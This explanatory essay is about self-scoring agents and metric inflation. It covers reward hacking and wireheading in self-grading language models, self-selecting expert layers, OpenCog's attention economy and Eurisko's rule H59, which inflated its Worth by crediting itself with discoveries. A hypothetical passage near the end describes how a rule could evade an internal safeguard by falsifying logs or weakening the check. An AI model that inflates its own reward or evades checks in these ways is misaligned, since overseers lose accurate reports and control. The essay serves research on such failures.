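# Agents that score their own contribution, and how their metrics inflate

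## What does it mean for an agent to score its own contribution?

An agent scores its own contribution when it produces, or can alter, the number meant to measure how much it has done. People do this when they fill in an appraisal form at work or mark their own homework. Some AI systems do it too. A language model may grade its own answers during training, and one component of a larger program may report how useful it has been to the rest. Many such arrangements are harmless. They become a problem when the score also decides how much reward, money or computing time the agent gets, because the agent can then gain by raising the number without improving its work. AI safety researchers have studied versions of this problem under the names reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading.

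In a simple example from the early 1970s, psychologists asked nine boys at a psychiatric hospital's school, all with a history of disrupting lessons, to rate their own behaviour in a reading class. Santogrossi, O'Leary and colleagues (1973) report in *Self-evaluation by adolescents in a psychiatric hospital school token program* that these ratings at first agreed closely with those of the teacher and independent observers, but that self-rating did not reduce disruption. Disruption fell when the teacher took over the rating and let the boys trade their points for prizes. It returned to its old level when the boys rated themselves again and could still earn prizes. Epstein (1978), in *Self Control Procedure for the Maintenance of Nondisruptive Behavior*, says the boys also overrated their conduct in that last phase, but warns that weak design may explain some reported failures of this kind.

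An AI example is a language model that learns to write summaries by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. The model grades each of its summaries between 0 and 1, and that grade is its reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, point out that such a model can increase its reward either by writing better summaries or by giving itself a 1 every time. A grade of 1 gives it the full reward even if the summary is nonsense. When Africa and Ting trained two small models this way, the grades were much higher than the quality justified.

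### The terms

An agent is anything that acts towards a result and can do so better or worse, such as a pupil, a trained model or part of a program. A module is a part of a system that has its own function and uses some of the system's memory or computing time. A module can be an agent even if it consists only of arithmetic. A metric is a number that stands in for something people care about, as points stood in for good behaviour in the reading class. It becomes a target once someone tries to raise it or a training procedure optimises for it.

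An agent's contribution is the difference between the result with the agent and the result had it been absent or less active. If the system achieves a value *V* with the agent and *V*₀ without it, the contribution is *c* = *V* − *V*₀. For a model that works alone, contribution and quality of work are much the same. In a system of many modules they can differ widely, because an excellent module that duplicates another adds almost nothing. *V*₀ is hard to observe because the system ran with the agent in it, so designers often have to estimate it.

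A self-score, *s*, is a measure of an agent's contribution that the agent produces or can alter. This includes a score that somebody else computes from records the agent edits. A rule in Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's discovery program of the late 1970s, had a self-score in this sense because it added its own name to the list of rules behind other rules' successes. Coupling is the link by which a score determines the reward or resources of the agent it describes. Inflation is the amount by which a score exceeds what it ought to measure, here *s* − *c*, where *c* is the agent's actual contribution. A module that contributes 5 and reports 8 has an inflation of 3, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the module is badly calibrated or has learned that high reports are rewarded.

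### Three conditions

Self-scoring is hazardous when the agent can influence the score, the score brings it reward or resources, and nothing outside the agent corrects the score. The first two conditions follow the definition of an instrumental goal in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). Under that definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Observed reward is what the agent actually receives, while intended reward would encourage the task the designers had in mind. Outside correction matters because it brings observed reward back in line with intended reward when they diverge.

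The case changes when the agent loses its influence over the score, as New York's high-school exit exams show. Teachers used to score these exams in their pupils' own schools. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, estimate that teachers inflated about 40 percent of the scores close to the pass marks. In the version published in 2019, Dee and colleagues estimate that an inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. After New York centralised grading, the tampering appeared to end soon afterwards, according to the Fordham Institute's *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York*. Passing still mattered as much to the pupils, but their own teachers no longer graded the exams. This is only a loose example of self-scoring, because the teachers raised their pupils' marks and not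 their own, perhaps out of a shared habit of sparing them a failed exam.

The coupling between score and reward can be removed instead. The boys in the reading class had full control of their ratings from the start, and their ratings matched the teacher's while there was no reward for high ones. Coupling also varies in strength. *An outlook on self-assessment of homework assignments in higher mathematics education* describes a trial in which university students marked some of their own mathematics homework. Third-year students seemed honest or even too cautious, but first-year students overrated themselves on average, and the weakest did so excessively. The teachers tolerated this because the self-marked tasks counted for at most 5 percent of the assessment.

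A designer may also leave influence and coupling in place and add outside correction. Ronald Drabman, a graduate student in the group that ran the reading class, suspected that the boys had moved too abruptly from the teacher's points to their own. He and two colleagues recruited eight very disruptive children and first taught them to match the teacher's ratings. The children then kept whatever points they gave themselves, unless a random check found a disagreement with the teacher. The checks became rarer and finally stopped. All three conditions then held, and the children could have claimed the maximum however they behaved, but they continued to behave well and completed far more reading than at the start.

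*Reward, cost, and self-evaluation procedures for disruptive adolescents in a psychiatric hospital* (Kaufman and O'Leary, 1972) describes another counterexample, an earlier programme in which the pupils also remained well behaved during a phase of self-reward. Drabman presents the study of the nine boys as a failed attempt to repeat that result. The three conditions therefore make inflation possible and advantageous, but not certain. Whether an agent inflates its score also depends on its habits, at least in children, and may depend on its earlier training.

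### Four ways for a score to run too high

Honest overconfidence needs no incentive. Heidemeier and Moser (2009), in *Self-other agreement in job performance ratings*, pooled 115 samples with nearly 38,000 people and found a correlation of only .22 between employees' ratings of their own work and their supervisors' ratings. In Western samples, employees also rated themselves higher than their supervisors did, by about a third of a standard deviation. This gap is an imperfect measure of sincere error because supervisors make mistakes too, and some employees may have inflated their ratings in hope of a promotion. Africa and Ting isolate sincere error more cleanly by including a condition in which the model grades itself but training does not use the grade. Any excess in that condition is overconfidence, and any increase in the excess once the grade becomes the reward is due to the coupling.

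Gaming differs from self-scoring because the agent exploits a metric that somebody else measures. For example, a pupil who copies a better student's homework gets a high mark even though the teacher's marking works as it should. Manipulating the measurement means interfering with the marking, as when a pupil breaks into the school's computer and changes the grade. Both examples come from Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, which groups them under a deliberately loose definition of wireheading.

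Most writers on AI distinguish gaming a measurement from manipulating it. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to encourage, and it includes both copying homework to get a good grade and altering the grade itself. Wireheading is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement, as in altering the grade. The word goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and let them stimulate themselves by pressing a lever, which the rats kept doing even as they neglected food and sleep. Everitt and colleagues prefer the term reward tampering, which they expressly say does not include gaming a reward function.

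Africa and Ting distinguish gaming from wireheading because the remedies differ. Designers can counter gaming with a reward that better captures the purpose of the task, but this does little against wireheading, which requires a system where the agent cannot get at its own reward signal. The line between the two is not always clear. For example, a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to have grasped the object. Africa and Ting count this as ordinary reward hacking, but one could equally say that the robot corrupted the information its reward depended on, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a form of tampering.

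Selection can produce inflated scores even if the agents learn nothing and are incapable of dishonesty. Suppose ten modules each contribute 5. Nine report 5, but the tenth reports 7 because of an accident in its initial settings. A rule that gives the work to the module with the highest score will choose the tenth every time. If the system also copies or strengthens the modules it chooses, overrating spreads.

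Something similar could happen inside a language model. Many large models contain mixture-of-experts layers, made up of several small networks called experts, only a few of which process any given token (a word or piece of a word). A separate component, the router, normally picks the experts. *Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) removes the router and has every expert perform the first step of its computation on the token. The norm (size) of the resulting vector serves as the expert's self-score. The experts with the largest norms, two out of eight in the smaller models, finish the computation and the others stop.

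Lv and colleagues worry about an "egoistic" expert. If one expert produces norms between 20 and 30 while the others produce norms between 10 and 20, it will receive tokens that the others might handle better. They tracked the norms and found that experts in the same layer settled on similar scales after the very start of training, and did so sooner with an extra penalty on uneven workloads. This is probably because all the experts train on one shared measure of error, so sending a token to the wrong expert raises the whole model's error. The shared error corrects each expert from outside, and the school experiment had no such correction in its last phase.

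Competition also limits the effect of inflation in such a design. If every expert in a layer doubled its norms, the ranking and the choice of experts would stay the same. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) removes this competition. Each expert runs whenever its norm exceeds a threshold, part of which the expert learns for itself, so all of them could run at once. Training adds a penalty for running too many experts. The penalty's weight rises when the share of active experts exceeds the planned budget and falls when the share is below it.

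### Goodhart's law and the special case of the self-score

Much of this follows from Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, quote Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A metric is useful because it usually rises and falls with the thing that matters, as homework marks tend to do with understanding. But when people rely on that connection and make marks the aim, pupils look for any way to raise them, including ways that have nothing to do with understanding, such as copying, and the connection weakens.

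In the usual examples of Goodhart's law, the agent has to act in the world to raise its score. A pupil who copies must find someone whose answers are good and hand in a page that satisfies the teacher. This takes some effort, and the teacher's standards, however crude, limit what will pass. Self-scoring can remove both constraints. A model that grades its own summary outputs the grade directly, so it can give itself a perfect grade whatever the summary is like. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that short-circuits its reward signal as a rather extreme instance of Goodhart's law, and an uncorrected self-grade makes this possible from the start of training.

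### Why designers use self-scores anyway

One reason to have agents score themselves is that it saves time and money. Schools use self-monitoring widely, and *Evaluating Technology-Based Self-Monitoring of Performance with Differential Reinforcement for Students with Disabilities* lists its advantages: it takes little of the teacher's time, is easy to adapt to each pupil and leaves more of the lesson for teaching. Developers of language models have the same problem on a much larger scale, since human judgements of model outputs are slow and expensive to collect. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) mentions "self-rewarding" schemes, in which a model generates its own training rewards, and "meta-rewarding" schemes, in which it also judges its own judgements.

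The grading can be simple. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces an instruction for the model to score a response out of five by adding up points. The response earns one point for being relevant, another for dealing with a substantial part of the question, and further points for usefulness, completeness and clarity. A model can apply this scale to thousands of answers without a human reader. But most of the criteria require judgement, so a generous grader can easily justify an extra point.

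The other reason to let experts score themselves is better information. A router predicts which expert suits a token and improves only by trial and error, whereas the expert's own computation already reflects how strongly it responds to that token. Lv and colleagues tested this before training any model of their own. They removed the routers from two finished models and used the experts' norms to choose among them. Mixtral kept up to 95 percent of its performance without any retraining. Phi-3.5 kept 71 percent at best, and its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 78 percent to 38 percent or lower.

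The norms thus carried real but uneven information, which became dependable only in models trained with self-selection from the start. In those models, self-scores did slightly better than routers. The best of the smaller self-selecting models averaged 44.5 percent across eight tasks, against 43.7 percent for the best conventional model with the same number of active experts. Liu and colleagues report a clearer gain in predicting text, in models of up to about 0.9 billion parameters.

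## How can a module that measures its own usefulness starve the task it serves?

The experts in a self-selecting layer all do the same kind of work, and a shared measure of error corrects any expert that takes tokens it handles badly. An attention module instead decides which items or processes receive a system's limited computing time or memory, a job called attention allocation. It solves nothing itself, so its value depends on what other parts of the system achieve with its choices. The easiest evidence of that value to get is the module's own record of what it chose.

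A theorem-proving program might hold 1,000 facts, of which 100 would help with the current proof. Its solver has time to try 100 facts per round. An attention module flags facts that look promising. The solver uses half its tries on flagged facts and half on unflagged facts picked at random, in case the module has missed something.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 facts would help a solver that has 100 tries. A careful module flags 50 facts, 20 of which help. The solver tries all 50, then makes its other 50 tries at random among the remaining 950 facts and finds about 4 more that help. The module reports its usefulness as the share of successes that it had flagged, 20 out of 24, or 83 percent. This measure looks sensible, since a module that flagged 50 facts at random would score only about 50 percent.

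Now suppose the module flags all 1,000 facts. It will have flagged whatever succeeds, so its score rises to 100 percent. But the flags no longer help the solver choose what to try, so all its tries are random and produce about 10 successes, down from 24 with careful flagging.

Without any module, the solver would also try 100 facts at random and succeed about 10 times. Careful flagging therefore contributes 14 successes, and flagging everything contributes none. The careful module has 20 successes on its record, so even an honest use of this measure inflates its contribution by 6. A module that flags everything has 10 on its record, which inflates its contribution by 10.

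The measure fails because it ignores flagged facts that did not help. Statisticians would call it a form of recall and would pair it with precision, the share of flagged facts that helped. Precision falls from 40 percent to 10 percent when the module flags everything, so it reveals the inflation. But precision alone can be inflated by flagging too little. A module that flags a single fact that is sure to help has a precision of 100 percent, yet the solver must find nearly everything else by luck and succeeds about 11 times in total.

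This can happen without any dishonesty by the module. A training procedure that compared flagging policies by the share of successes they flagged would select the policy that flags everything.

### How a small overstatement grows

So far the bad score has cost the solver only its guidance. The loss can become much larger if the score also determines how much computing time the module receives. A simple model shows how this happens. Let *a* be the share of the system's resources that goes to attention and 1 − *a* the share that goes to the solver, and let the output be

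*Q* = √*a* × (1 − *a*).

The square root gives attention diminishing returns, so the first hour spent choosing what to work on is worth more than the tenth. The multiplication makes guidance worthless without a solver to follow it.

Output is highest when moving a little of the resources from one part to the other no longer raises it. A little more attention adds output at the rate (1 − *a*)/(2√*a*), and a little more solving adds it at the rate √*a*. Economists call these rates marginal products, and each one measures a part's contribution by how much output the system would lose if it used slightly less of that part. They are equal when *a* is one third, where *Q* is about 0.385. Measuring the loss from removing a part entirely doesn't help divide the resources, because output falls to zero if either part is removed, so both would be credited with all of it.

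After every round, the system adjusts the budget by multiplying the ratio *a*/(1 − *a*) by the module's score divided by the solver's score. If the scores are equal, the budget doesn't change.

In the first case, the module always reports a score of 1.2, regardless of results, and the solver always gets a score of 1. The budget starts at the ideal division, with a third for attention, so the ratio of attention's share to the solver's is 0.5. The ratio rises to 0.6 after one round, 0.72 after two and about 3.1 after ten. By then attention takes 76 percent of the resources and output is down by 45 percent. After twenty rounds attention takes 95 percent and output is down by 87 percent. Output falls only because the solver has less time to work.

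In the second case, the score is tied to results but biased. The system scores each part by its marginal product but always overstates the module's by 20 percent. As the module's share grows, extra attention becomes less valuable and extra solving more valuable, so the module's score falls relative to the solver's. The budget split stops changing when 1.2 × (1 − *a*)/(2*a*) equals 1, which gives *a* = 0.375. Output is then only about 0.6 percent below its maximum.

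The table sets these two cases beside a third, in which a detached module is too modest and always reports 0.8.

| Round | Always reports 1.2: attention's share | Output lost | Always reports 0.8: attention's share | Output lost | True value plus 20%: attention's share | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 38% | 0.6% | 29% | 0.8% | 38% | 0.6% |
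| 5 | 55% | 14% | 14% | 16% | 38% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 76% | 45% | 5% | 44% | 38% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 95% | 87% | 0.6% | 80% | 38% | 0.6% |

After one round, the detached score of 1.2 and the biased score both overstate their module's value by a fifth and do the system almost no harm. They diverge afterwards because the biased score falls as attention becomes too plentiful and the detached score does not.

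The module that understates its usefulness does nearly as much damage in ten rounds as the one that overstates it, although it does so by taking too few resources and leaving the solver without guidance. In this model, therefore, whether the score is tied to the module's marginal product matters more than whether it is too high or too low. If a tied score were twice the true marginal product, attention would settle at half the resources and output would fall by 8 percent. A tied score would have to be about six times too high to cause the 45 percent loss that the detached module causes in ten rounds.

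Occasional correction can therefore greatly reduce the loss. Suppose the module reports 1.2 in four rounds out of five, and in the fifth the system scores both parts by their true marginal products. In this model, one true measurement immediately restores the ideal division, however far the budget has drifted. Output then never falls more than 9 percent below the maximum, and the average loss is about 3.4 percent. A fixed limit on the module's budget would also contain the damage, without any measurement. With attention capped at half the resources, the loss from a module that inflates its score in this way could not exceed 8 percent.

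These figures depend on strong simplifications: there are only two parts, resources move freely between them, and the best division never changes. Recovery after a true measurement is instant because of this particular formula and budget rule, and would take several rounds under most others. The model also assumes that somebody can measure marginal products, which is the hard part in practice. It leaves out any human response to the collapse in output, though an engineer would probably intervene long before round twenty. The comparison between the cases is more reliable than any single number because it rests on a general feature of scores that respond to results, which is that they fall when results worsen and so slow the module's growth, as a constant score cannot.

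### Would a unified system let this happen?

One reply is that a module cannot take resources for itself, so the rest of the system need not act on its claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, made a similar argument about goals in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). In his example, a subgoal has an estimated 90 percent chance of serving a larger goal. If the stored estimate rose to 100 percent, the AI would give the subgoal more time and resources. The subgoal would thus appear to have a reason to raise its own estimate, much as an attention module appears to have a reason to raise its own score.

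Yudkowsky rejects this "rogue subgoal" picture. In his account, a single higher-level process chooses every action, including any change the AI makes to itself, based only on how well it predicts the action will serve the system's top-level goals. Raising the estimate of a subgoal's usefulness beyond what the evidence supports would take resources from other goals, so the process would have no reason to do it. He applies the same reasoning to attention. In his example, an AI crossing a room gets distracted and trips over a banana peel. It then works out which heuristics drew its attention to the distraction and lowers their priority, and raises the priority of those that had suggested watching the floor.

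As Yudkowsky notes, the argument holds only if the system looks far enough ahead to detect the interference with its other goals. The budget rule in the model multiplies one number by another without looking ahead, and many real schedulers and training procedures are closer to that than to an AI reflecting on a fall. The argument also barely covers systems that look ahead but have poor information. If the module's report is the only evidence of what it achieves, a decision process that pursues only the final goal may still reasonably give the module a large budget.

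In the same work, Yudkowsky is sceptical of using markets to manage intelligent systems, as some designers have proposed. He argues that human economies run on self-interest because evolution made people self-interested, but a community of AIs with shared goals could simply direct resources to its most effective thinkers. That may be right, but with or without a market, somebody has to find out which thinkers are effective.

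### An economy of attention in OpenCog

Ben Goertzel and his colleagues built a market of this sort, or part of one, for OpenCog, an open-source project that aims at artificial general intelligence, and for its predecessor, the Novamente Cognition Engine. Both systems store knowledge as a network of nodes and links, which the developers call Atoms. An Atom might stand for a ball, the idea of nearness or a relation between two concepts. Programs called MindAgents work on the Atoms, for example by drawing logical inferences from them. There are far more Atoms than the MindAgents can process at once, and far more possible inferences than they can carry out, so the system has to prioritize.

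*Economic Attention Networks* (Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues, 2009) describes the method, in which every Atom has two numbers. Short-term importance represents how urgent the Atom currently is and influences how much processing it gets. Long-term importance represents how much the Atom is worth keeping in memory, and a forgetting process deletes Atoms that have too little of it. The system treats the two numbers as separate currencies.

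In the simplest version, an Atom's new short-term importance is its old importance, minus rent, plus the wages it earns for being useful. The Atoms with the most short-term importance make up the attentional focus, roughly the set of items the system is currently working with. An unused Atom keeps losing importance to rent until it drops out of focus. Atoms also pass some of their importance along links to other Atoms that tend to be in focus at the same time, so a few useful Atoms can bring related ones into focus.

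Ikle’ and colleagues make rent rise slowly with an Atom's importance. Atoms with less than a twentieth of the recent maximum importance pay nothing, and above that point rent grows with the logarithm of the Atom's importance relative to the maximum. An Atom at the recent maximum therefore always pays the same multiple of the basic rent, however high the maximum is.

The two currencies are not exchangeable. Goertzel explains why in *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, an earlier account of the design. An Atom with a long record of usefulness should be able to secure its place in memory, but only recent usefulness should let it buy attention now. Keeping the currencies separate blocks one way a module or item could keep getting attention for its past usefulness.

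#### Who decides that a wage was earned?

In this economy, an Atom doesn't report its own value. A MindAgent that finds an Atom valuable sends it a stimulus, and the CogServer, the program that runs the system, acts as a central bank and converts the stimulus into importance. An Atom can't set its own price either. Goertzel proposed equal wages for all Atoms, because MindAgents that paid different prices out of their own funds would sometimes choose inferior Atoms to save money. Like the facts in the theorem-proving example, Atoms have no self-score to inflate.

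The MindAgents are closer to the attention module, because they choose Atoms, use them and then score how useful they were. Ikle’ and colleagues describe how this would work for logical inference. The inference process chooses each step with a probability that depends on the short-term importance of the Atoms involved. It then rewards those Atoms in proportion to the step's usefulness, defined as how much the step increased the confidence of Atoms in the system's memory. The rewards affect which steps the process is likely to take next.

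The inference process produces the confidence, so it is partly scoring its own work. If it assigned too much confidence to its conclusions, it would over-reward the Atoms that led to them and return to those Atoms more often. The design makes this failure possible, but Ikle’ and colleagues do not report it. Their experiments instead tested how well the network stores patterns and recalls them from noisy cues. They found that it could store about as many patterns as a Hopfield network of the same size, a standard model of associative memory, provided that each pattern was small enough to fit in the attentional focus.

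A self-score also affects the scorer's own budget. Goertzel's design includes this effect, on paper. MindAgents pay for the processor time they use, and the local part of the system they belong to, called a Unit, pays them for contributing to the system's goals. More useful MindAgents can therefore buy more computation. The Unit, not the MindAgent, decides the reward, but the equations contain only a term for rewards received and don't specify how the Unit should establish what each MindAgent contributed. Elsewhere in the design, credit assignment, which divides responsibility for a result among the parts that produced it, is one of the system's cognitive processes.

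In *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky had described the choice that such a Unit faces. In the section *Local Responsibility*, a salesman, Charles, makes the sales that his manager, Bill, asked for. But Bill had not checked the inventory, and the sales embarrass the firm. Under a local scheme, Bill rewards Charles for doing what he asked. Under a global scheme, Charles gets nothing because the sales served no top-level goal. Local reward is easy to build, since each decision involves only an agent and its supervisor. Rewarding an Atom because a MindAgent found it useful is local, while rewarding a MindAgent for contributing to the system's goals is global and needs much more information.

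In July 2008, OpenCog's wiki said that the system tracked the importance of Atoms and that the overall design called for doing the same with MindAgents. When a developer quoted the passage in the mailing-list thread *filing bugs & RFEs against OpenCog*, Ben Goertzel replied that he and Joel Pitt were "still working out the quirks" of attention allocation. The project's planning site later marked the feature as implemented. Its entry, ferrouswheel's *Economic Attention Allocation*, describes wages for both Atoms and agents that perform tasks leading to the system's goals, but gives no test of whether the wages matched contributions. OpenCog's repository page, in a list of core components as of 2024, gives a data-routing system as the replacement for the design's "attention bank".

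#### What a fixed money supply can and cannot do

The total amount of each currency normally stays constant, although the controller can create or withdraw some. This prevents an Atom from inflating its importance by adding to its own balance, because any gain has to come from the central bank or another Atom. It also limits the effect of a general increase in stimulus. If every MindAgent handed out twice as much, the system could raise rents in proportion, since Ikle’ and colleagues set the adjusted rent by dividing recent wages by the number of Atoms in focus. The higher wages and rents would roughly cancel out, just as doubling every expert's norm changes nothing in a layer where experts compete.

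A fixed supply limits how much can be misallocated, but it does not prevent favouritism, because it carries no information about which part deserves the resources. Suppose ten Atoms hold 100 units each and a faulty process keeps overrating one of them. Conservation holds the total at 1,000, but if the favoured Atom reaches 550, the other nine are left with an average of 50. In the numerical model, resources always add up to one, so every gain for the attention module is likewise a loss for the solver.

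Some figures that guide the system's choices also lie outside the fixed supply. In Goertzel's design, goals fund their subgoals with promises of payment. A goal with 10 units and two alternative subgoals can promise 10 to each. The first subgoal to claim its money gets it, and the goal withdraws the other promise. If both subgoals are necessary, as when a player must get the ball and then deliver it, the promises limit the two payments to a total of 10.

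The total promised can thus exceed all the money in existence, even though actual payments stay within that amount. Promises affect which actions are selected even before anyone redeems them, because the selection process favours goals with large promises and a good chance of success. Goertzel recognised that agents would have to issue promises responsibly and relied on a few simple rules to make them do so. All promises ultimately start from the top-level goals, which limits what can create them, and a goal can withdraw a promise at any time.

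Ikle' and colleagues also describe a version of the network that redistributes income. After collecting rent, it gives welfare payments to Atoms in deficit, and after paying wages, it taxes Atoms in surplus. With suitable settings, the network moves towards a state in which no Atom makes a profit or a loss. This would restrain runaway growth like that in the first numerical case, but it would not distinguish an overrated Atom from one that had earned its surplus. The developers note that such convergence is not always desirable.

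### What eBay found when it switched off its advertisements

Search advertising offers real measurements of the accounting error in the theorem-proving example. A company pays a search engine to show a link to its site, and it pays again each time someone clicks. To judge whether the money is well spent, it can count the sales that follow those clicks. This method credits the advertisement with every sale it preceded, including sales to people who would have come anyway, just as the attention module takes credit for every success it flagged.

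In a made-up example, a company spends $100 on clicks, 100 sales follow, and it earns $10 on each. If 95 of the buyers would have bought without the advertisements, the advertisements brought in only $50, a loss of 50 percent. Crediting them with all 100 sales would put that figure at $1,000, a return of 900 percent.

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, measured the difference with large-scale field experiments at eBay. The clearest case was brand keywords, which are searches that include the company's own name. A person who types "eBay" into a search engine is probably already on the way there, and the ordinary results include a free link to the site. Advertising to such people is a little like flagging every fact in the store, because the advertiser is sure to have reached the customers who arrive.

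eBay stopped buying brand advertisements on MSN, which belongs to Microsoft, but went on buying them on Google. If the advertisements had been bringing in visitors, total traffic from MSN should have dropped sharply. Blake and colleagues, in *Supplement to “Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness”*, first compared the number of clicks before and after the change, counting paid and free links together. The total was 5.6 percent lower once the advertisements had gone. Even on this rough comparison, about 94 percent of the traffic remained.

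The rough comparison still overstates the advertisements' effect, since people may shop less at some times of year. eBay's advertisements on Google had not changed, so traffic from Google would show the same seasonal changes and could be used to allow for them. Blake and colleagues conclude that brand advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit.

For other searches, such as those for a type of product, the advertisements did influence people who were new to eBay or rarely used it. But most of the money went on clicks by frequent users, whose purchases the advertisements did not affect, and the average return was negative. Estimates made without an experiment had been much too high because people who are about to buy something are also more likely to search for it and click, so clicks and sales rise together whether or not the advertisement persuades anyone.

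The experiments are evidence of misattributed contribution, not of deliberate inflation. The clicks and sales could all be real, but the mistake was to assume that a click caused the sale that followed it. This is troubling because even honest, careful records can lead a company to misdirect its budget. A company that set its spending by attributed sales would pay most to reach the customers it was least likely to lose.

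The findings may not apply to every advertiser. eBay was already famous and had free links in the search results, so customers could easily find it without the advertisements, while a little-known company might lose many of its visitors if it stopped advertising. The brand experiments also measured only short-term effects. But eBay could switch the advertisements off in one place and leave them on in another, which let it observe the result without them instead of guessing. The designer of an attention module often can't run this kind of test.

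## How did parts of Eurisko and other early learning programs claim credit they had not earned?

eBay could find out what its advertisements contributed by switching them off. The designers of early learning programs rarely did the same for each rule, because their programs had many rules and a single success could depend on several of them. They relied on cheaper evidence, such as a note of which rule had created an idea or which rule had acted just before a reward arrived. In the best-known failure of this approach, a rule in Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko gained credit by writing its own name into the notes.

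### Rules that the program could edit

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat presented as his doctoral work in 1976. AM started with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and modified and combined them using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples of a concept. It rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers. But the journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the proportion of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent after AM's first 200 discoveries. Lenat decided that heuristics written for sets were a poor guide to arithmetic and that the program needed to find new ones for itself.

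Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes each concept as a unit, which is a record with labelled slots. The unit for an energy gun in a war game, for example, has slots for the type of weapon, its range and the damage it does. Lenat stored heuristics as units too, with slots for the conditions in which they apply and the actions they take. A heuristic that modifies concepts can therefore also modify other heuristics.

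At first, Eurisko's changes to its heuristics nearly always produced useless rules, because each heuristic had one large block of code for its conditions and another for its actions. Lenat and his colleagues gradually divided these blocks among many specialised slots, reducing the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Eurisko then began to produce good heuristics. For example, it found that multiplying numbers was quick but finding all the ways to factorise a number was slow, so it formed the rule that a fast algorithm for an inverse operation is usually worth looking for, even if the program will need the operation only once.

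Eurisko's errors involved two slots, each holding a number that changed with results. The first, Worth, rated how useful something was from 0 to 1,000. Energy guns started at 500, but their Worth fell to 100 over many simulated battles because ships armed with them kept losing to opponents with enough armour to be invulnerable to them. The second slot rated how useful the energy gun's unit had been to the program itself. That figure fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and learned little.

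The second slot, MyCreator, names the person who typed in a unit or the heuristic that created it. Lenat kept such records so that heuristics could find patterns in them, for example in everything a new heuristic had tried to produce.

Worth also indirectly affected what Eurisko did next. The program first chose a topic, then a task within it, and then heuristics that might help with the task. Other things being equal, it tried specific heuristics before general ones, fast ones before slow ones, and those with a higher Worth before those with a lower one. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) explains the reasoning behind such an order. A program should try its most powerful heuristics first, but a heuristic's power in a given situation is seldom known in advance, so the program has to use something like its average usefulness instead. A heuristic with an inflated average would therefore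 run before better ones.

### How H59 reached a Worth of 999

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it but could not see what made it so good. When they monitored it as it ran, they found that whenever the program produced a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of the conjecture's discoverers.

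H59's Worth was therefore a self-assigned score. The conjectures would have been just as good without H59, so its contribution was zero, or slightly negative if you count the computing time it used.

Lenat doesn't give the formula that turned discoveries into Worth, but a made-up example shows why a rule like this can rise so fast. If ten heuristics each find one good conjecture overnight, and each discovery is worth 10 points, each heuristic gains 10 points, while a rule that puts its name on all ten conjectures gains 100. It would gain even more if the other heuristics improved.

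Such a rule is also easier to find because it is short. In discussing AM's successes, Lenat observes that a program searching without much understanding will often find useful ideas if they are short expressions in its language. The same should be true of harmful ones. "If a conjecture has a high worth, add this rule to its discoverers" needs only one condition and one action, whereas a good rule about fleet design or number theory has to capture something true about fleets or numbers.

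People investigated because the score was so extreme. A rule that added its name to only one good conjecture in ten might have settled at a believable 700 and attracted no attention. During the war-game project, Lenat reviewed the program's results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. This kind of outside correction keeps self-assigned scores accurate, but it depended on his being able to tell what each rule was doing, which took some time with H59.

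### Why a safeguard inside the program was not enough

Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included any safeguard he added.

This openness was deliberate. Russell Greiner, who worked on the project with Lenat, explains in a draft, *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981), that the program's components had the same form as facts about mathematics or circuits, and that the same functions could edit both. Some of the draft describes plans, and Greiner says users still made almost all the important changes. By 1983, however, Eurisko was making some itself. In several places it replaced an equality test with a faster, stricter one. Most of its changes of this kind were useless or caused errors, but a few were improvements.

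Suppose a safeguard compared each list of discoverers with a log of which rules were running at the time, and deleted any name that didn't belong. A rule could get past it by adding a false entry to the log, narrowing the conditions under which the check applies, or lowering the check's Worth so that it runs too late. This could happen without any planning. Eurisko constantly produced altered rules and kept those that scored well, so an alteration that happened to disable the check would keep its unearned points and survive. Adding a second check would not help, because it would be just as easy to edit.

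Lenat's solution was to put a little of the code in a protected layer, or "meta-level", which Eurisko's rules could not edit. He does not say what it contained or how well it worked. To stop H59, it would have had to control which code could write to the list of discoverers. If it had protected only the formula for Worth, H59 could still have supplied that formula with false names.

The restriction went against the idea of a program that could improve every part of itself, but Lenat may not have given up much. He had hoped Eurisko would make useful changes to its own control code, but reports that its attempts had always led to bugs. Yudkowsky later objected to a more ambitious form of the restriction, which seals off an AI's goal system from the rest of the AI.

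### Two bad rules that did not last

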